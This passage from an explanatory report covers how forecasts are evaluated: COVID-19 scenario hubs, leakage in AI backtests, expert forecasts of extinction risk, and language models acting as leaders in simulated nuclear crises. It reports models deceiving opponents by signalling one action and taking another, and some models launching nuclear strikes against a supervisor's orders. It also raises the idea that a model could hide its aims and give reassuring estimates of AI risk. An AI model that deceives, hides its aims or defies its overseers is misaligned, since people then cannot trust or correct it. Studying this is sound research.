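Analysts can still check parts of the projection. Blood surveys show how many people the virus has infected, and dividing deaths by that number gives the share of infections that are fatal. If the projection's values for that share and R₀ are about right, its death toll is roughly right for a population that carries on as normal. No real population would do that while hundreds of thousands of people were dying, so the figure is better treated as a measure of the threat than as a forecast.

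Matching the total is also weak evidence that a model has the details right. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of the French epidemic using contact patterns from before the pandemic. After the overall level of contact was rescaled, the model overestimated total hospital admissions by about 2%. But it overestimated admissions among adults under 65 by 24% and underestimated them among older people by 10%. A health ministry could have used it to estimate the total number of beds needed, but not to decide which age group to protect.

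### Scoring projections that begin with "if"

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, set up in December 2020, found a partial way to test conditional projections. In each round, its organizers usually chose two uncertain factors, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how easily a new variant would spread. They set a high and a low value for each, which made four scenarios. Four to nine teams then independently projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead for each scenario.

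A bad projection can result from a bad scenario or from a bad model. If a team assumed 80% vaccination and only 60% of people got the vaccine, its model might have been fine. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate the two in the 14 rounds released to the public:

1. They dropped all weeks after an unexpected variant had become dominant, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
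2. For the remaining weeks, they compared the scenarios with actual vaccination and with what researchers had learned about the variants, and kept the one or two closest to reality.
3. They scored only the projections for those scenarios and weeks.

The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's scenarios held for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant made them outdated. Omicron emerged so suddenly that the Hub canceled one round of projections before releasing it.

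The scoring rule penalizes both wide ranges and misses. For a 95% range from l to u, the penalty is the width, u − l, plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range. If a model projects 100 to 200 admissions and there are 210, the penalty is 100 + 40 × 10 = 500. A wider range of 80 to 220 would have contained the outcome, and its penalty would have been only 140. The weighted interval score combines such penalties for ranges of several widths, and lower scores are better.

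The Hub also combined the teams' projections into an ensemble by averaging their probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. The choice matters when models disagree. If one model's range is 80 to 120 admissions and another's is 180 to 220, averaging the ends gives 130 to 170, which is very unlikely under either model. Averaging the probabilities gives a range of about 80 to 220. From the fourth round, the Hub also left out the most extreme values.

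The ensemble did much better than the single models. Its 95% ranges contained the actual number of hospital admissions 80% of the time, compared with 42% for the typical model, though 80% is still well short of 95%, so even the ensemble was overconfident. Howerton and colleagues ranked it against the individual models on 42 combinations of round and outcome. It came first in 19, more than any single model, and in the top three in 39. But its central projection correctly projected a rise in only 24% of the periods when the numbers were rising, which hospitals most need to know about. It also missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though the scenarios had covered how easily Delta spread. Howerton and colleagues think this was partly because protection from vaccines faded unexpectedly fast and people changed their behavior when cases were low in early summer.

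Howerton and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their method. If the models were good, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the best projections, but they did so in only 24 of the 42 combinations. In the others, the ensemble sometimes did well for the wrong reasons. Selecting scenarios afterwards also favors the Hub, because an official reading four projections in real time doesn't know which will apply. They suggested rerunning the models with corrected assumptions. This would test the models better, but it wouldn't show how useful the original projections had been to that official.

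The method also does not test the difference between scenarios, which is what matters for policy. The Hub's projections with and without booster shots for most age groups informed the US decision in September 2022 to recommend them. Howerton and colleagues could score only the projection for the policy that the country adopted.

A total can also hide errors in more recent projections. In August 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expected the combined winter peak of hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) to be within 20% of the previous winter's. It was 15% lower, so the outlook was correct. But CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* shows that the COVID-19 peak was less than half the previous one, although the agency had expected it to be similar or higher. Its COVID-19 scenarios did predict the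 timing of the peak to within about a week.

### How AI systems can see the answers

Backtests on COVID-19 are much less trustworthy when the forecaster is an AI system. A language model trained in 2025 has been trained on years of news and research about the pandemic. If it is asked to forecast from data that stop in October 2020, it may use memorized information about what happened next. This use of information from after the forecast date is called leakage. A model that has memorized the outcomes of half the test questions, and forecasts the rest with its true accuracy of 60%, will score 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%.

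*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) tests whether AI advisers could have controlled past pandemics better, using American data from April to December 2020. The advisers' training data may include later judgments about which policies worked. No state followed their advice in 2020, so a transmission model has to estimate the effects of that advice. A good score could therefore come from hindsight, errors in the transmission model or good advice.

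In a more informative example, Mao and colleagues used three language models to estimate how French people would change their contacts in response to infections and government rules, then fed the estimates into an epidemic model. For the autumn of 2020, this gave an average error score of 1,298, compared with 2,443 for a version based on phone mobility data. All three language models came out years after the events, so their training data could have included what happened. But the errors were largest in forecasts that ran into France's second lockdown, which the researchers had left out of the models' inputs. This suggests that the models were not simply recalling dates, though they could still have drawn on accounts of how French people reacted to lockdowns. Testers can hide the dates and the name of the virus, but a model might still recognize the epidemic from the shape of its curve.

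Leakage can also come from the data. Hospitals often report late, so the count for a given week changes over the following weeks. In 2026 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that Empirical Research Assistance, their AI system for writing scientific programs, had beaten the CDC's ensemble by 11% on COVID-19 admissions for 2024–25. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that Google's forecasts had used the corrected counts, whereas the CDC's forecasters had only the first reports. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count had later changed:

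| Later change in the latest count | Google's error as a share of the CDC ensemble's |
|---|---|
| At most 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Google had no advantage where the first report was already accurate. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts accounted for 20% of the reported gain. This kind of leakage can occur even if a language model has memorized nothing, and checking the model's training date would not catch it.

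Some developers take precautions against leakage. *ViroGym* (2026), a set of tests for AI models of viral proteins, ranks models on predicting the pandemic virus only if their training data end before the period they have to predict. It excludes one newer model, ESM3, because that model was trained on later sequences of the virus. As a result, the tests provide the least information about the newest models, which people are most likely to use.

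### Forecasts made before the outcome

The surest way to avoid leakage is to submit forecasts before anyone knows the result. Google did this in the winter of 2025–26 with a revised system. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of AI-written models matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. Google Research (2026) discloses that Nicholas Reich, a co-author, runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, but the forecasts were on record before the hospital counts came in. Bracher and Funk, who had found the fault in the earlier test, accept the new result as convincing. The faulty backtest had therefore overstated the first system's performance, but the approach itself worked.

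Other AI systems have also done well in real time. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a model that performed poorly when it entered the CDC's influenza challenge in 2022–23. By 2024–25 it ranked first of 36 on two measures of error but eleventh on a third, which compares each model with the others. According to *A prospective real time early warning system to anticipate onsets and peaks*, a system that uses Google searches detected 98% of the outbreak onsets in the 2024–25 season, an average of five weeks ahead.

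Hospitals can use these advances every winter, but the forecasts are for diseases with years of past seasons to learn from, in populations that already have some immunity and mostly go about their lives as usual. A new pandemic has no past seasons, and at its start reported cases may rise simply because laboratories have begun testing. Governments also need to look further ahead than the four weeks that most of these forecasts cover, and their own decisions will change the result. In Mao and colleagues' forecasts, a change of government policy caused the worst errors even for a virus covered at length in the language models' training data.

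Martinson and colleagues' RSV result is a small step toward testing on a new disease, because the system had little hospital data to learn from, but doctors have known RSV for decades and it returns every year. *EpiEvolve* (2026) tests a language model on American COVID-19 admissions as one variant replaced another. The model stores a record of its past errors, which helped most with the variants least like earlier ones. This test is closer to the problem of a new pathogen, but the virus was still the same, and the model's training text might have covered the past data used in the test.

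*EpiWorld* (2026) notes that when AI systems learn which measures to recommend from simulated epidemics, their policies transfer poorly to other diseases or periods. Researchers can test a method that estimates a measure's effect by simulating the same epidemic with and without the measure, then comparing the estimate with the true difference. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) does this in 27 experiments and reports an accuracy of at least 0.85. Such a test can expose a method that gives wrong answers even under its designers' own assumptions, but it can't check whether those assumptions are true of real epidemics.

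A developer could simulate a new pathogen by removing all data on one disease from a system's training set, then testing how well the system forecasts that disease from its first few weeks. This is practical for a small statistical model but much harder for a language model, because it is difficult to remove every mention of a disease such as measles from the training text. For language models, a better option is to record a forecast at the start of every unfamiliar outbreak, including the many that soon die out. Within a few years there would be enough outcomes to check whether the forecasts identify which outbreaks will grow, though perhaps none of those outbreaks would have kept a whole country at home.

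## Expert and AI forecasts of human extinction and other catastrophes

Nobody would be left to check a forecast of human extinction that came true, whereas forecasters can usually compare an outbreak forecast with the outcome within months. People still estimate the probability of extinction, and debates about AI and pandemic policy often rest on an unstated guess about it. The largest systematic attempt to collect such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022. The forecasters disagreed widely and few changed their minds, so researchers have looked for ways to judge forecasters without waiting for the outcome.

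### The tournament of 2022

The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests on questions such as who would win a foreign election. Those questions had resolved within about two years. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, describes the tournament's four stages in an interview, *#200 – Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

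1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams with other superforecasters, and experts did so with other experts. They could then revise their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

FRI paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful, and participants wrote more than five million words. They forecast both extinction and catastrophe, which FRI defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median estimates for the period up to 2100, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and Karger's interview:

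| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | nearly the same |

For AI and nuclear war, the experts in the table are specialists in the relevant field, and only about ten were nuclear experts. Experts and superforecasters agreed on natural causes, where scientists can estimate a rate from millions of years of asteroid impacts, so superforecasters do not give lower numbers for everything. The two groups were far apart on AI and nuclear war, where no such record exists.

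Even the end of the century will barely show which group was right. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will have had a 99% chance according to the superforecasters and a 94% chance according to the experts. It will favor the superforecasters by only

0.99 / 0.94 ≈ 1.05

to one.

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that pays particular attention to extinction risks. Commenters on FRI's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were not serious, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

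### Why few people changed their minds

During the tournament, the experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this narrowing to the debate, because news about AI during those months may have changed people's views.

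Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because they did not face the embarrassment of having their forecasts for 2100 scored. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

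The format may also have been at fault. Participants argued in written comment threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. In some threads, an expert cited estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster answered that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

FRI's follow-up study makes poor discussion a less likely explanation. It brought together 22 people, half chosen for their concern about AI and half for their skepticism.

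The concerned group's median forecast for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and by the end Karger thought they understood each other's arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly converged. Both groups also estimated how they would update their forecasts in response to events that might happen by 2030. Learning the answer to even the most informative single question would, on average, close the 25-point gap by only about one point. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when such an outcome might happen.

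### How the wording changed the answer

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. It then asked them again, this time showing them the known probabilities of eight or ten events, some of them very rare. The median for extinction fell to one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to one in 30 million.

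Several respondents seem to have used the numbers only to say "very unlikely". When FRI removed the rarest examples from the list, these respondents picked the lowest remaining number, so the low answers are no more trustworthy than the high ones. As of the 2024 interview, FRI had not tried the same experiment on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to probabilities, so the effect would probably be smaller, but even a hundredth of it would be larger than the gap between them.

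In *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, a chapter on judging the risk that nuclear deterrence fails, Booker warns that people find it hard to tell a probability of one in a million from one in ten million. She advises analysts to ask for odds, rankings or comparisons unless an expert is used to thinking in probabilities.

Officials can still use such estimates to check whether a decision depends on which one is right. Suppose a program would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, and is worth its cost if it removes at least 0.01 percentage points of risk. It would remove 0.3 points on the experts' estimate and 0.038 on the superforecasters', so it is worth its cost on either. If the threshold were 0.1 points, the program would be worth its cost only on the experts' estimate.

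### What the first results showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
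| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results alone favors the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying these ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to one, but only if the results were independent. Faster progress in language models led to all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

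By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate.

These results provide little evidence about extinction, because someone can correctly forecast how AI systems will do on a mathematics test and still be wrong about whether governments will control such systems. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are a reason to take them more seriously on how capable AI will become, but the experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the effects of advanced AI than about when it would arrive. In 2022 the experts expected it by 2046 and the superforecasters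 by 2060. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

FRI also checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. With 169 people, a correlation generally has to be above about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the check could have missed a weak one. It might also have missed a stronger one if 38 questions were too few to measure skill well. Short-term accuracy has so far given no reason to prefer either the 6% or the 1% forecast.

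The public's results show why a forecast shouldn't be trusted just because it looks reasonable. On the resolved questions, the public was only about as accurate as a tournament participant at the third percentile. Yet its first estimate of extinction risk, 5%, fell between those of the two skilled groups.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that never predicts a catastrophe will do very well on such questions until there is a catastrophe, so a high score on them is weak evidence of an ability to predict one.

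The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would be much stronger evidence for the experts' forecast (a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1) than a no would be for the superforecasters' (about 1.09 to 1).

### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

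Analysts who need an answer sooner can test experts on other questions. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke began developing in the 1980s, experts first answer seed questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. The analysts then give more weight to the experts who did well.

For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, about 5% of the true values should fall into the lowest bin, 45% into each of the two middle bins and 5% into the highest.

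Suppose that an expert answers ten seed questions and that the true values fall into the bins in the shares 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Half of them lie outside the expert's 90% ranges, when only about one in ten should. The model measures the mismatch with

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of seeds, sᵢ is the observed share in bin i and pᵢ is the expected share. Here

D = 20 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)] ≈ 10.6

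If the expert were well calibrated, D would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a value at least this large would occur about 1.4% of the time. That probability, 0.014, is the calibration score, which *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes as the p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probability statements were accurate. An expert with one true value in the lowest bin, four in the second and five in the third would score about 0.68.

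An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score. If the overconfident expert in the example is twice as informative as the well-calibrated one, their weights are in the ratio 0.028 to 0.68. The overconfident expert still gets only about 4% of the total weight, because their ranges miss the true value so often.

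Experts are often overconfident. Booker writes that their 90% ranges can be two or three times too narrow. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, looked at 33 uses of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

Cooke's weights do less well on new questions than on the seed questions used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that they beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies when tested on the same seeds. This is expected, because the method favors experts who did well on those seeds. Analysts rarely learn the answer to the question they care about, so they set the weights on some of the seeds and test them on the rest. In these tests, the weighted combination was less well calibrated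 than the equal one but much more informative, and it won in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines the two. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, left out one seed at a time and found that both ways of combining experts beat relying on the single best one, but that Cooke's weights no longer clearly beat equal weights.

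Even a perfect result in these tests would show only that skill carries over from one seed question to another, and the seeds may not resemble the target question. An analyst could ask nuclear specialists how many first-level missile warning conferences American officers held in 1979 (the answer is 78). Good answers to such questions would show that a specialist knows the warning system and the limits of that knowledge, but not that the specialist can judge whether a president would launch. Whoever chooses the seeds also influences which experts get more weight, since questions about radar would favor engineers and questions about past summits would favor diplomats. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane add that the method is fairly demanding to carry out.

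The tournament's 38 resolved questions could be used like seed questions, to give more weight to the forecasters who answered them more accurately. But accuracy on these questions was unrelated to views about extinction, so the weighting would probably change the estimates of extinction risk very little.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring can be used to score forecasts on questions whose answers are unknown. The organizers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue that forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and judge well will best predict its median by giving their own best estimate of the truth.

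Their model supposes that forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. Let x be what a forecaster believes, m the median that she expects from the other group, and a and b the importance she gives to the truth and to the prize. She loses

a(f − x)² + b(f − m)²

by submitting the forecast f, and the loss is smallest when

f = (ax + bm) / (a + b)

If she expects the others to reach the same conclusion, m equals x and she reports what she believes. The trouble starts when she thinks that they are wrong. Suppose she expects 400,000 deaths from an epidemic but thinks the other group will say 280,000, and she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best forecast is then

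(400,000 + 3 × 280,000) / 4 = 310,000

The prize has rewarded the forecaster for withholding most of what she knows. If nobody notices the error, both groups will make it and still win their prizes, because their forecasts will agree closely.

Karger and Monrad's team recognized these problems and recommended using forecasters with good records, in groups large enough that useful information is unlikely to reach only one group. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large groups are therefore less likely to miss information that few people have found, but they don't help with a mistake that everyone makes or a fact that nobody can look up.

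A study of reciprocal scoring recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten things that would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group was entered in a prize lottery. Their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better, so reciprocal scoring did about as well as rewarding accuracy, and both did better than the lottery. On a second measure, which used the forecasters' whole ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61).

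This is good evidence that the method gets people to make an effort. But the panel that participants had to match was good at such questions, with a median score of −0.87, so the experiment could not show what happens when the panel is wrong.

The second study came closer to that. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 and how much each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would reduce them. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. No one can check the rankings directly, because the country did not try each policy separately, but the forecasts of total deaths can be compared with the actual numbers. The forecasters' combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by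 the end of September.

Some later studies agreed with parts of the policy ranking. Others found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy. The forecasters were, however, judging a stricter order than most American states imposed. The totals do show that skilled teams can agree closely and still be far off. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although they put the average difference at only 15%.

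The 2022 tournament also scored participants on how well they predicted each other's views, and those who did best gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. This might mean that better judges see less danger, but it might just as well mean that people with common views find it easier to guess what others think, because most people assume that others think as they do. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, but the others may have been wrong about AI.

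In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make the more modest argument that the method would be worth using even if it improved plans for only the next one to five years. At least some outcomes will be known over that period, so researchers can check whether the groups share an error.

### AI forecasters

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that AI systems are close to the accuracy of top human forecasters and are improving rapidly. ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues created, tests AI systems on a standard set of questions about future events. *The copier line* explains that its results are closer to a tie with superforecasters than to a clear win for AI, because many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

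Most AI forecasters are not that good. *The copier line* also compares ForecastBench entries with the market prices they were shown. Of 527 entries, 437 did significantly worse than the market and would have done better by copying the price. The best systems may keep improving, though. Astral Codex Ten expects the next year or two to show whether they level off near the human level, because world events can't be predicted much better than that, or go far beyond it.

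Neither outcome would settle whether forecasting skill transfers to unprecedented events. Contest questions resolve within months, and many have relevant history, such as earlier elections or past prices. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. AI systems have had even less time to build a record of long-range forecasts.

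Ordinary scoring is also not very sensitive to differences between small probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 6% scores 0.0036 and one of 1% scores 0.0001. A single bad forecast on an even-odds question would outweigh that difference, although a sixfold difference in the risk of extinction matters a great deal.

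AI forecasters are easier to test than human ones because they can answer thousands of questions, which few people would have the patience to do. Suppose an AI gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events. About ten should happen if it is well calibrated, about 60 if the true rate is 6%, and about one if the true rate is 0.1%. This test would show whether the AI's 1% forecasts are accurate for rare events of familiar kinds. Organizers could also separately score forecasts of things that happen for the first time, such as the first AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. These would be a better proxy for catastrophe than elections or oil prices, although people work to achieve most firsts in technology and few are trying to cause extinction.

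### Language models as simulated experts

Some analysts replace the expert panel with a language model, which plays several experts, such as a virologist and a security analyst, and gives an estimate as each. One of the two methods in the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues allows simulated experts to supply the inputs for a model of AI risk. Simulated experts cost little and are always available, so an analyst can update hundreds of estimates whenever a new AI system comes out.

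The usual argument for trusting simulated experts is that their answers correlate with those of real experts. But correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they match. If human experts give four attacks probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, and the simulated experts give 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the correlation is perfect, even though every simulated answer is ten times the human one. This difference might not matter for ranking the attacks, but it would matter for estimating the damage. And if the human experts are wrong, a simulation that matches them exactly will be wrong too.

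Forecasts may also agree because one was copied from another. Language models are trained on published text, which includes the tournament's results and Ord's book. A model that gives a 3% risk of extinction from AI may be repeating the experts' median, just as the human participants who cited Ord repeated his figures. If so, its agreement with the experts is not additional evidence that they are right.

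A large simulated panel can also look more informative than it is. If each pair of experts has errors with a correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With ten simulated experts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. The different job titles make little difference if the same model is behind all of them. Human experts share errors as well, since they read the same papers, but they have not all had the same education and career.

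Analysts can test simulated experts with Cooke's method, as long as the answers to the seed questions became known only after the model's training ended. They can also use models from several developers and check whether a model's answers contradict each other. In Booker's example of a contradiction, an expert puts the chance of an event at 5% and later puts the chance that it won't happen at 90%.

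Asking an AI how dangerous AI is poses a special difficulty, because a fault that makes a model dangerous could also distort its estimate of the danger. A safe model might put the risk at 1%, and so might an unsafe one that was concealing its aims or had learned in training to sound reassuring. If both are equally likely to give that answer, it is no evidence of whether the model is safe. A model from another developer helps only if it doesn't have the same fault, and its developer may have the same reasons to want a low number. For a decision aid's inputs about whether an AI system would act against its users, analysts would do better to rely on tests of the system's behavior and on human experts who have no stake in the answer.

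## Language models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can put a language model in charge of an imaginary country and record what it does, even if the model's own estimate of how dangerous it is is worthless. Most published experiments of this kind have found that models escalate, sometimes to nuclear war. In 2026, however, one team's models kept finding ways out of a crisis until the team told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. It is not yet clear how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the games.

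### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight imaginary nations, all played by copies of one model. On each of 14 days, every nation chose actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model then described the consequences. The team tested five models from three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination. They told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

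All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. When the simulation began calmly, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in about one action in 500. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 didn't use them in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human ratings, used them in about 7% of its actions and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

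The team also scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, with posturing scored 4 and violence 28. Fifteen acts of posturing therefore count as much as one nuclear attack, so the averages can mislead. In the calm scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 and Llama-2-Chat 4.44, although GPT-4 took no violent actions and Llama-2-Chat took about six per run. GPT-4 scored higher partly because it took about three times as many actions overall.

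In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter reran the calm scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear attacks fell from about six in ten runs to none. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. The tendency to escalate therefore depends heavily on the set-up, at least for this model. But they did not measure whether the nations still achieved their aims, and a nation that disarmed at once would have scored very well. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study of 12 later models had results similar to those of the original study, and some of those models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

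None of these experiments included human players, but Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts for *Human vs. Machine* and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired, causing Chinese casualties, and they recommended a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams of experts in 80 games.

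GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a difference of up to about 18 percentage points could go undetected, so the agreement may be weaker than it looks.

The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and Lamparth's team wrote of the "farcical harmony" of their discussions. Describing all of them as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what they recommended. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to stand in for a particular foreign leader, because it suggests that describing the leader to the model would hardly affect the result.

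### Payne's tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one stronger in nuclear weapons and the other in conventional forces. In every turn, each model went through three steps:

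1. In the reflection step, it assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. In the forecast step, it predicted the opponent's next action and gave its confidence.
3. In the decision step, it chose a public signal of what it would do and then an actual action, which did not have to match.

Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The program gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Actions at the nuclear levels also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. Only the side whose action escalated knew it was an accident.

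In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike. In 16, at least one side threatened the other's cities. All-out nuclear attack occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest choice any model made was a return to pre-crisis positions, in about 7% of decisions. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who backed down after only 14% to 25% of them, depending on how Payne counted.

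The models also misled each other. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but went beyond them 60% to 70% of the time at higher levels, so its early consistency was a poor guide to its later actions.

The figure of 20 games out of 21 is less informative than it sounds. Six of the 30 options count as nuclear use by the tournament's definition, and two of those are threats rather than strikes. An average game had about 31 choices, so two players choosing at random would almost certainly have picked one of the six at some point:

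1 − (24/30)³¹ ≈ 99.9%

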